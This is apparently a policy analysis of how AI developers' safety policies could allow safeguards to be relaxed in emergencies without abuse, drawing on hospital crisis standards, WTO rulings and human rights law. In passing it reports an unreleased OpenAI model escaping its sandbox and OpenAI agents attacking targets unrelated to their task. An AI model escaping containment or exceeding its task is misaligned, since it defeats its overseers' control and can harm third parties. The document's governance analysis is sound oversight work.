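In January 2022, the Saint Alphonsus Health System asked for crisis standards to be activated again because staff were off sick and blood was running short. This time the committee recommended a statewide declaration, but Jeppesen disagreed. After reviewing capacity region by region, he activated the standards in only three southern districts (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, *Idaho activates crisis standards of care in three health districts*). He ended them on 15 February, after health systems there reported that they were back to contingency operations and the committee agreed.

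Idaho's procedure was fast. The director decided on the day the committee met in the first case, one day later in the second and three days later in the third. Hospitals also had to show what they had already tried before the state would act. The committee's independence is harder to judge. The director chooses its members and can remove them, and some of them represent hospitals and the hospital association. All three requests led to an activation, but all three may have been justified, so it is unclear from this record whether the committee would have rejected a weak one.

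Idaho also kept its emergency rule longer than planned. Officials expected the rule to expire after the legislative session, around March or April 2021, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Board of Health and Welfare adopts rule for timely activation*. But Jeppesen was still relying on "the temporary rule" when he ended the last activation, according to the department's *Idaho deactivates crisis standards of care as conditions improve* (2022). The Idaho Legislature's *Crisis Standards of Care Act* now adds a check from outside the department by requiring the director to report to the governor and legislative leaders, within a week if feasible, on the exact nature of the shortage and the plan for relieving it.

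### Hospitals that declare for themselves

Some states left the declaration to hospitals. Under Illinois's COVID-19 guidelines, hospitals were to activate crisis care once they had exhausted their resources and reached triggers chosen beforehand. Romney and colleagues describe a ten-step process in Colorado's plan, with local triggers for asking the governor to declare a disaster and bring in crisis standards. Idaho's rule falls between the two, since a hospital may ration by its own protocol in an emergency even if the state has not acted, but only the director can declare crisis standards.

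A hospital is usually the first to know that it is in trouble, and state officials looking at statewide totals may not notice. The hospital may also wait for a declaration that never comes, as hospitals did in New York.

ASPR TRACIE nevertheless saw little point in a hospital declaring an emergency on its own without legal protection, relief from regulations and practical help from the state. Its reviewers recommended that any declaration cover the whole state and include clear measures to help the hospitals under most strain. This is expert opinion, since nobody has compared patients' outcomes under hospital and statewide declarations, but the reasoning is sound. A hospital acting alone might refuse someone a ventilator while another hospital has one to spare, and only someone who knows what both hospitals have can prevent that.

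ASPR TRACIE mainly objects that self-declaration is useless. It discusses abuse less, probably because a hospital gains so little by declaring a false crisis, but an AI developer could gain a great deal by doing so.

### Separating the person who declares from the person who gains

Gross complained that the people who want to use written emergency powers are usually also the ones who interpret them. The obvious remedy is to bar anyone who would gain from an emergency from declaring it. That separation matters even if everyone involved is honest.

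Suppose lowering a safeguard prevents 50 units of harm if an emergency is real and causes 20 units of harm if it isn't. Someone who cares only about total harm should lower the safeguard when the chance of a real emergency is above about 29%. At 29%, the expected benefit (29% of 50) roughly equals the expected harm (71% of 20).

Now suppose a company makes the decision. It gives full weight to both harms, but it also earns 15 units from lowering the safeguard, whether or not the emergency is real. Even without exaggerating the evidence, it will act once the chance of a real emergency passes about 7%, a much lower threshold than it would use if it had nothing to gain.

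A governor, by contrast, can have an incentive not to declare a crisis. If a governor would lose 15 units of political standing by declaring one, the chance that the crisis is real has to pass 50% before a declaration looks worthwhile. This fits the pandemic, when far more states failed to declare real crises than declared false ones. So a drafter who takes the decision away from a company eager to declare an emergency shouldn't give it to an official who would find declaring one embarrassing.

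A serious objection to separating the roles is that the people with the most to gain often know the most. A developer's staff understand the model, its safeguards and its failures far better than an outsider could in an afternoon. Idaho addressed this by letting the hospital make the request and present the evidence while someone else decided. This made use of the hospital's knowledge but still required it to persuade people who could refuse.

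### What could count as an emergency for an AI developer

The table lists some emergencies that a relaxation clause might cover, and what people could observe in each.

| Possible emergency | What people could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A wave of cyberattacks that the model could help to stop | Confirmed break-ins at hospitals, power companies and similar services; how well the model repairs the same flaws in tests | Attackers may benefit from the model as well |
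| An epidemic in which a filter blocks medical research | A declaration by a public health authority; requests from verified researchers that the filter refused | The blocked answers may also help someone make a pathogen |
| A safeguard that has itself started to cause harm | Error logs, such as a filter refusing to help poison control staff | Repairing the safeguard may be better than lowering it |
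| Another developer about to cause a catastrophe | Outside tests of its released models; government intelligence about unreleased ones | Its internal work is secret, and rivals gain by calling it reckless |
| A war or attack in which a government asks for help | A signed order and its legal basis | The government may want the safeguard lowered for other reasons |

In every row, the drafter needs evidence both that the emergency exists and that lowering the safeguard would relieve it. The first is usually easier to get. A national cybersecurity agency can count break-ins, but it can't tell from the count whether releasing a model would help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic called for both kinds of evidence in its 2023 clause but dropped the second in its 2025 footnote. The row on other developers also needs tests that keep ordinary competition from counting as an emergency.

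A drafter should also avoid indicators that the company controls. Hospital planners like such indicators, because a hospital that can shorten its own waiting times can relieve its own shortage, but they are dangerous in a relaxation clause. If a company may lower a requirement whenever its monitoring system "is not ready", it can create that condition by underfunding the monitoring team.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

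Anthropic's November 2026 finding about its own research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has been met. Crossing the threshold in that case calls for more protection, but relaxation clauses pose the same measurement problem.

In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", short of the doubling that would meet the threshold. Zinner recounts that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the policy's example, that would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate the two with confidence. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers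 at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic's account then changed quickly. In a share prospectus filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, relying partly on what it expected from future models.

Part of the trouble is that benchmarks show faster progress only long after the research behind it is finished. The cause is also hard to establish, because a company may be improving faster thanks to more staff or computing power. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, but it also believed that AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

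Anthropic's policy deals with the delay by counting a doubling that the company observes "or expect[s]". This lets the company act sooner, but outsiders can't easily check an expectation. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing forecasts for future models, among other things. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Its filing doesn't include the names of the future models or estimates of how much acceleration they will bring and when.

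A drafter can let forecasts tighten a safeguard but require confirmed events before anyone loosens one, because a wrong forecast does more harm when it removes protection needlessly than when it leads the company to take precautions too early. Waiting for confirmation will sometimes delay the response to a real emergency.

### The chief executive and the safety officer

When experts with the same data disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, the outcome depends on who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

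The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer know the models well and can act within hours. But the chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power over the policy, because the same person interprets it and approves decisions made under it.

Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. These measures offer some protection against misuse because they make a bad decision harder to hide, but they don't give any employee the power to stop one.

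### The board and the Trust

When marginal risk plays a major role in a Risk Report, the board and the Trust must both approve it, so either can refuse. This gives a say to people who don't run the business day to day. But directors still have to consider the company's finances, and both bodies depend heavily on evidence that the company's staff have prepared.

The board and the Trust may also never be asked to decide. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also judge whether that role is "major", those two control whether anyone can overrule them. Anthropic handles redactions better. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust thinks so, and for highly capable models an outside reviewer then becomes involved. A relaxation clause could similarly let any one of the four demand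 a vote by the board and the Trust.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic's outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review itself.

A reviewer can correct the impression that a published report gives. METR, which worked on the August report, told the public that the acceleration was greater than the published version suggested. An evaluator with access to several developers could also compare their safeguards, much as a state official can see which hospitals have spare beds.

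Outside evaluators can be slow. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing. It wasn't responding to an emergency, but even Anthropic's standard timetable gives reviewers 30 days to comment. Their comments are advisory and may arrive after the board and the Trust have decided, though Anthropic hopes to change the order. Evaluators also depend on the company for access, and nobody elected them. They are well suited to confirming facts, such as whether a model helps defenders, but less suited to deciding how much risk the public should bear.

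### Governments as judges and as a source of pressure

A government can claim to act for the people who would bear the risk. It has intelligence about attacks and foreign developers that companies lack, and voters can remove it. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation.

But a government may itself want the safeguard lowered. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation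 Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The dispute concerned limits on use, not the safeguards in a frontier safety policy, but it shows what a company may face if it refuses a powerful customer. A military that wants a filter removed could describe its own need as the emergency.

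The government has also pushed for more restriction. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. Officials who can act this quickly could stop a dangerous release that a company's board had approved. They could also threaten another withdrawal to extract a concession, and a company that had just lost its best products for 19 days would find it hard to refuse.

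The rule about separating roles should therefore also apply inside government. If the military would use the unfiltered model, a civilian cybersecurity or health agency should confirm the emergency. A government request should start the company's procedure but should not determine its outcome.

For most emergencies, the best arrangement is probably a version of Idaho's with a more independent committee. The chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would make the request and show what else the company had tried. An outside evaluator or a civilian agency would confirm the facts, and the board and the Trust would both have to approve the request. Any of these parties could block a justified request, so the policy should require each of them to answer by a deadline and give reasons.

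### Emergencies that leave no time

Some emergencies may require action before a committee can meet. In a fast-moving disaster, Idaho's director can activate crisis standards alone, provided he convenes the committee as soon as reasonably possible. The Institute of Medicine likewise accepted that after a disaster without warning, hospitals may have to change patient care immediately and get the declaration later.

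An AI developer could allow its chief executive to lower a safeguard alone for a day or two during an attack. The safeguard would then return automatically unless the board and the Trust approved an extension. But frontier companies do almost everything in a hurry, and a product launch can feel as urgent as an attack. Idaho's director convened his committee before all three activations, and the first time, it met and advised him on the same day he made his decision. A company that kept a few directors, trustees and an outside evaluator on call, like the duty officer in Massachusetts, would seldom have a good reason to act without them.

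## Keeping competitive pressure from counting as an emergency

An AI company will face pressure from competitors far more often than a real emergency. The people who approve its requests to lower a safeguard need a way to tell the two apart, which is difficult because a race between AI developers can itself be dangerous.

### The case for counting competition

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives one version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building advanced AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

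The argument behind Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is that if a careful developer stops, careless ones set the pace. The careful developer also loses customers, investors and researchers to them, and therefore loses its influence over how the industry treats the most capable models. On this argument, it may do less harm by lowering one safeguard to keep up than by keeping the safeguard and falling behind.

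Amodei believes this influence is real. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's recollection. He also concedes that a company can have this influence without being in the lead, although leading helps. Mowshowitz (2026) builds on that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic could set an example from second place and that by racing for the lead it makes others race too.

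### What happens when every developer argues this way

To see the flaw, suppose five developers each add 0.2 units of risk with their safeguards in place and 1.0 without them.

| Developers that have relaxed | Total risk | Added by the latest one | Increase over the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 31% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 24% |
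| 5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 19% |

Each developer that relaxes its commitments adds 0.8 units of risk, so the fifth adds as much as the first. The fifth can make the marginal-risk argument that joining the other four raises the total only from 4.2 to 5.0. Those figures are correct, but the percentage increase is smaller only because the others have already raised the risk. If one unit stood for 1,000 expected deaths, the first and fifth developers' decisions would each add 800 expected deaths. When all five act on the marginal-risk argument, the total rises from 1.0 to 5.0.

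One company still has to relax its commitments first, and that company can't claim that an 80% increase is small. A clause that accepts forecasts, as Anthropic's 2025 footnote did, removes this obstacle. If all five developers had such a clause and each expected another to relax, all five could relax even if none of them was reckless.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps less than it seems to. If one developer drops to 1.0 and the other four settle at 0.9, the total is still 4.6, unless the clause's separate condition on overall risk prevents the others from settling there.

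### When a lone holdout changes little

The fifth company may reply that its restraint achieves almost nothing. The public still faces 4.2 units of risk, and the company loses business to prevent another 0.8. Whether this is a good reply depends on how the risks combine.

Adding up developers' risks makes sense for dangers that arise separately inside each company, such as a developer losing control of its own model. Suppose each developer without safeguards has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Four of them together have a 3.9% chance and five have a 4.9% chance, so the fifth adds nearly its full 1%, contrary to the holdout's reply.

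Misuse can be different, because someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one unguarded model. If anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous abilities, a company does little harm by removing its own model's filter. The company would still have to show that the other model is as capable as its own and as easy to use. A model that saves a novice months of work adds danger even if experts could already manage without it.

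The holdout may also be right to relax if keeping up lets it make everyone else safer. Its research or influence would have to cut the risk from all five developers by more than 16% to bring the total from 5.0 to below 4.2. Holding out could also backfire if its customers moved to unguarded rivals and the move raised the risk from those rivals by more than 0.8 units. Both are possible, but a company that uses either argument to justify relaxing should have to produce evidence, such as a safety technique that its competitors adopted because of its work.

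Recent events cast some doubt on the idea that no developer can slow down alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a forthcoming model might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Neither company waited for its rivals to agree. But these pauses were short, and they don't show that a company could survive one lasting a year or more.

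### How the law separates emergencies from rivalry

Governments also have reasons to call an economic problem an emergency. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty, lets them suspend some rights when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), an expert interpretation of that power, require the danger to be exceptional and "actual or imminent". It must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of essential institutions. Under the principles, "economic difficulties per se" can't justify suspending rights.

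Under the same principles, a government may not suspend rights if ordinary measures would be enough, or "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". It has to justify its actions, and nobody has to accept its judgement that they are necessary as final. The principles don't bind governments by themselves, but they cover most of what a drafter needs.

The phrase "per se" separates an event from the harm it may cause. If an economic collapse left a country without food, the threat to people's lives could count as an emergency, but the collapse alone would not. Similarly, a competitor's success might lead to a catastrophe without being one itself.

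World Trade Organization (WTO) cases are closer to the AI problem, because the government claiming an emergency may also be an economic rival of the one complaining. Members may break their trade commitments to protect essential security interests during a "war or other emergency in international relations". Russia relied on this exception when Ukraine complained about restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that a WTO panel had no power to review its decision to use the exception.

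The WTO panel in *Russia* (2019) disagreed. It ruled that governments have some freedom to decide what their security interests are, but the emergency must exist as an objective fact. Otherwise a government could cancel its obligations whenever it wanted to. The panel wrote that invoking the exception was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". Political or economic differences don't qualify unless they also raise concerns about defence or public order. An emergency generally means armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country.

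Russia still won the case. According to the legal note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, the panel found that an emergency had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014. Russia had been reluctant to describe the emergency. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest, refugees and sanctions in a neighbouring country, then pointed to a document in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. Although Russia had carried out the annexation, the panel did not consider who was responsible for the emergency.

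The panel was also lenient about whether the restrictions served Russia's security. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) argues that the panel's reasoning on this point was circular in economic terms, although the result fits the design of the treaty. An AI policy could have the same weakness if it tested whether an emergency existed but not whether lowering the safeguard would help.

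The 2018 US steel and aluminium tariffs better match the case of a company worried about its market position. The US government argued that imports harmed domestic producers and therefore threatened national security. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. AIST's *WTO Rejects Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* quotes the finding that the evidence did not show a war or other emergency in international relations. The WTO's *United States* notes that the same three people sat on the related panels. The four rulings therefore amount to one opinion.

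The rulings had little effect. The US trade representative's office strongly rejected them and maintained that the WTO could not review questions of national security (USTR, 2022). The government then announced an appeal to a body whose appointments were deadlocked. According to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, this put the cases on hold indefinitely, so the tariffs could stay. A good definition of an emergency is of limited use if the party claiming one can ignore rulings against it.

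China had answered the tariffs with its own, and CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes a later ruling that China's tariffs also broke WTO rules. WTO members may retaliate, but they normally need a ruling and permission first. A competitor clause could work the same way. A company that believed a rival was reckless could ask to relax its commitment, and someone else would decide whether the rival had been reckless.

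President Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025 shows what can happen when "emergency" is left undefined. The order cited high prices, inadequate supply and hostile foreign powers, and also mentioned America's ability to stay at the forefront of technology. In May, fifteen states sued, arguing that US energy production was at record levels and that the government was using a false emergency to rush projects past environmental review. They had to make this case under the National Emergencies Act, which does not define an emergency. The order also left wind and solar power out of its definition of energy, which an administration concerned only with a shortage would have had little reason to do.

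### Five tests for a relaxation clause

The legal texts and the hospital plans together suggest five tests, and a request should have to pass all of them:

1. The harm comes from outside the company.
2. It is happening now or is imminent.
3. Lowering this particular safeguard would itself reduce the harm.
4. The company has already tried measures that give up less protection.
5. Lost revenue, market share or technical lead never counts, either as the emergency or as a reason to reject a lesser measure.

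A company can get around the first test by helping to create the danger. For example, it releases a powerful model, a rival rushes out a response with weak safeguards, and the company then cites that response as the danger. The rules shouldn't ban every such request, because the victims of an attack need help whoever provoked it. But the company should have to explain how its own releases contributed to the danger, and the people deciding should demand stronger evidence if those releases contributed a lot.

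A company can easily claim that an emergency is imminent because alarming forecasts are always available. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He used the forecast to argue for more caution, but another executive could use a similar one to argue for less. A clause should therefore require an event that has already happened, or specific evidence that one is about to, such as an attacker's captured plans.

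The third test rules out most competitive claims, because lowering one company's safeguards rarely makes another company's model safer. To get around it, a company can argue that relaxation brings in revenue, which pays for safety research that eventually protects everyone. A clause can exclude this argument by counting only direct effects on the harm named in the request. That would sometimes block a relaxation that would have reduced total risk by the 16% in the example. That loss is probably worth accepting, because any company can make the argument about research funding at any time.

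Trying lesser measures first can become a formality. A company might write to a rival on Friday, get no reply, and lower its own safeguard on Monday. An outside evaluator could check what the company had tried, as Idaho's officials did with hospitals.

A company could get around the last test by describing a lost lead as a loss of influence over safety standards or, as happened with steel, as a threat to national security. One remedy is to make the company give up any revenue it earns from the relaxation, so that it has less reason to request one on weak evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. A written rule would make such sacrifices depend less on the company's willingness at the time. It wouldn't remove the whole gain,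 however, because the company could still profit later from customers it won during the emergency.

### Appeals to a hostile state's progress

The hardest claim to refuse is that a hostile state, usually China, is catching up. A clause that copied the WTO panel's definition would allow this claim, because US-China relations could easily count as "heightened tension". The clause should distinguish between a state that is making progress in AI and one that is using AI in an attack or preparing to do so. A claim that a state is making progress is only about who is ahead, and the fifth test excludes such claims.

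The strength of the argument also depends on which safeguard the company wants to lower. A filter that refuses to help people make pathogens does little to slow AI research, so removing it would not help anyone keep ahead of China. Weakening the protection of model weights could help China steal the model. The argument is strong only against safeguards that slow AI development, such as a pause in training or a limit on using AI to do AI research.

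People who worry about both China and AI disagree about how much time there is. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026) is less optimistic in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

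Lifland's fallback shows that competition with a state can be a serious reason to move faster. But the fallback comes after a pause and a failed negotiation. Only governments can conduct that negotiation, so one company can't establish that it has failed.

A company may also say that its evidence is secret, as Russia did. The clause can then require confirmation of a specific threat from an official who has seen the intelligence and whose agency doesn't want the model for itself. A general statement that the country must win would not be enough.

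### Sharing the load before lowering protection

Hospital plans illustrate the fourth test. In Massachusetts, state officials try to move patients, staff or supplies before a hospital activates crisis standards. Suppose one hospital has 10 intensive care beds and 14 patients who need them, while another nearby has 10 beds and 5 such patients. The first hospital on its own is in crisis and has no bed for four of its patients, but the two hospitals together have 20 beds for 19 patients, so everyone can get one. New York City could use empty beds upstate in 2020, whereas Alaska's largest hospital had few such options a year later.

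AI developers could share the load in a similar way. If defenders need a powerful model to repair flaws during a cyberattack, another developer may already have one with adequate safeguards. The company would then refer the defenders to that competitor, as a full hospital sends patients elsewhere. Since the company would rather keep the business, its willingness to refer them is a good check on whether it cares about the attack or the sale. If no other model is suitable, the company could give verified defenders access to its own and leave the filter in place for everyone else.

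When the danger comes from a rival's poor safeguards, the company can offer the rival its own filters, tests and warnings about attackers. In the five-developer example, one developer has relaxed its safeguards and the total is 1.8. The total rises to 2.6 if a second developer does the same, but falls to 1.0 if the second developer helps the first restore its safeguards.

This won't always work. A hospital in difficulty wants help, but a developer that dropped its safeguards because they slowed it down may refuse to restore them. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and competition law restricts some agreements between them. A relaxation clause can still require a serious offer of help and a record of the reply.

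### Agreeing on a pace

A developer that drops its safeguards because it fears falling behind its rivals needs some assurance that they will slow down too. In autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways to provide that assurance.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because their rivals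 would slow down too.

In November he added an outline for legislation that would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says its own pause came "at a real competitive cost".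 But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty for cheating would be. Without a checker, each company would again have to guess what its rivals were doing, and in the example, such guesses allow all the companies to relax their commitments at once.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's figures. He also pointed out that the score reflects only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach a model skills such as coding, which can make it far more capable without changing the score.

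Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this loophole. He compared models whose weights anyone can download and found that, at the same perplexity, capabilities improved about 52% as fast as they did among the best such models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies neatly to those models, especially if a cap pushed companies to work harder on other methods.

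Lifland's group has estimated how much time the waiting periods would buy. These are its median estimates:

| Wait before a new model may help improve later ones | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait is modelled as starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The 14-day estimate assumes the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid acceleration. The uncertainty is large. The group also favours a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to find these measures inadequate, but it still supports the waiting periods and thinks practising them is useful.

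By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the delay is slightly longer. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, because Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from its next model while its researchers keep working, so the underlying progress hardly slows. A company can therefore make a large commercial sacrifice that barely delays dangerous capabilities. When a company asks to drop a safeguard because of its commercial cost, the people deciding should separately assess how much protection the safeguard provides.

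None of these measures comes close to the years that Lifland thinks are necessary, but an agreement could still keep developers from lowering their other safeguards. If one of the five developers in the example refuses and the other four keep to the agreement, the total risk is 1.8. If all five have competitor clauses, the same refusal could raise the total to 5.0. A drafter can prepare for an agreement by committing the company to a stricter limit as soon as named competitors accept the same one. If a competitor refuses, the company can publish the refusal and ask the government to step in, but the refusal alone should not entitle it to lower a safeguard.

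## Limiting what may be relaxed and making it end

Even in a real emergency, a company may ask to lower more safeguards than it needs to, or to keep them lowered for longer than it needs to. A relaxation clause therefore has to limit which safeguards the company may lower, how far and for how long. Hospital plans set all three kinds of limits, with mixed results.

### The floor

Human rights law has a list of protections that stay in force in any emergency, and the list is easier to defend because it is short. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government facing an emergency may restrict where people travel and whether they gather, but it may never torture or enslave anyone, or punish people for acts that were legal when they committed them. It also may not jail people merely because they can't fulfil a contract, and it is hard to imagine an emergency in which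 doing so would help.

Hospital plans have similar floors, such as the Massachusetts rule that a triage team may never count race or disability against a patient. But a floor can conflict with other parts of the same plan. ASPR TRACIE found that some state plans inadvertently included biases about age and disability, and federal civil rights officials asked several states to change theirs. Similarly, an AI company might promise never to weaken the protection of its model weights, while a definition elsewhere in the policy excludes most of the insiders who could steal them.

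A safeguard is a good candidate for the floor if no plausible emergency would require lowering it, particularly if the damage would be permanent.

| Safeguard | Could an emergency require lowering it? | Could the company undo the damage? | On the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Rarely, because people can use a model without holding a copy | No, thieves keep their copy | Yes |
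| Filters that stop the general public from getting help with biological weapons | No plausible case | No, users keep what they learned | Yes |
| Incident reports, logs and channels for staff complaints | No, people handling an emergency need the information | Only partly, because nobody can recreate missing logs | Yes |
| Filters against help with hacking | Yes, if defenders need to test the flaws that attackers are using | Only partly | No |
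| A delay before release | Yes | Partly, by withdrawing the model | No |

Protecting model weights is already close to an industry norm. METR found it in all twelve published policies except Naver's. A power company cut off from the internet during an attack might need its own copy of a model, but the developer could install one on secured machines at the company's site without lowering the standard of protection.

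Commitments on incident reports and staff complaints should be among those that can't be relaxed, because they help outsiders find out whether a company is abusing the relaxation clause. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its policy. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. A relaxation clause should state that promises like these continue during an emergency, when managers may be least willing to hear complaints.

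The floor also has to be low enough for the company to keep. Anthropic's firm promise on known chemical and biological weapons covers its protections, not their results. The company expects these measures to keep the risk acceptably low, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". This is a sensible way to write a floor because a company can control its precautions but not its attackers' skill.

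### Proportion and substitute protections

The Covenant allows governments to restrict some rights, but only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". Colorado followed a similar principle when it activated crisis standards for hospital staffing and ambulances but never for ventilators.

Many other states had planned mainly for the most drastic step, ventilator triage. ASPR TRACIE found that few plans described how to relieve a shortage or keep hospitals' responses consistent. It recommends that planners focus on getting patients and supplies to the right place. If that fails, it recommends that the state give hospitals suggested ways of providing care, so that staff don't have to invent their own.

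An AI developer can narrow a relaxation by specifying the model, safeguard, users and task it covers. For example, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong by annawang (2026), proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of a new model's exact weights with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, but only to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage that a newly trained, corrected model could counter. A standards body or legislature would then have to confirm or revoke the auditor's decision by a deadline.

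Limiting the users can matter even more than limiting the model. Suppose a company has 10 million users and one in a million would use hacking help to attack someone. If the company removes its filter for everyone, it helps about ten attackers. If it exempts only 2,000 verified defenders, the chance that any of them is an attacker is about 0.2%, even at the same rate of misuse.

The company should also replace some of the protection it removes. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed different safeguards for different settings. For general access, a model's filters had to withstand intensive attempts to break them, while for sufficiently trusted users the company could rely on access controls and monitoring. In an emergency, a developer could similarly lift a filter for verified defenders but log every request they make. People could review the logs daily and cut off anyone who strays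 from the task.

A series of small relaxations can get around a rule that relaxations be proportionate. Five successive cuts, each removing a tenth of the remaining protection, look modest individually but leave only 59% of the original protection. Decision-makers should compare each request with the original level of protection, and the clause should cap the total reduction.

### Expiry and renewal

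Hospital crisis rules usually end when conditions improve. That works reasonably well when officials can count beds and patients, as Idaho's did daily. The end of an AI emergency may be harder to recognise. Attackers can pause for a month and then resume, and a company that earns money from a relaxation has little reason to announce that the danger has passed. A relaxation clause therefore needs an expiry date as well as a condition for ending the relaxation early.

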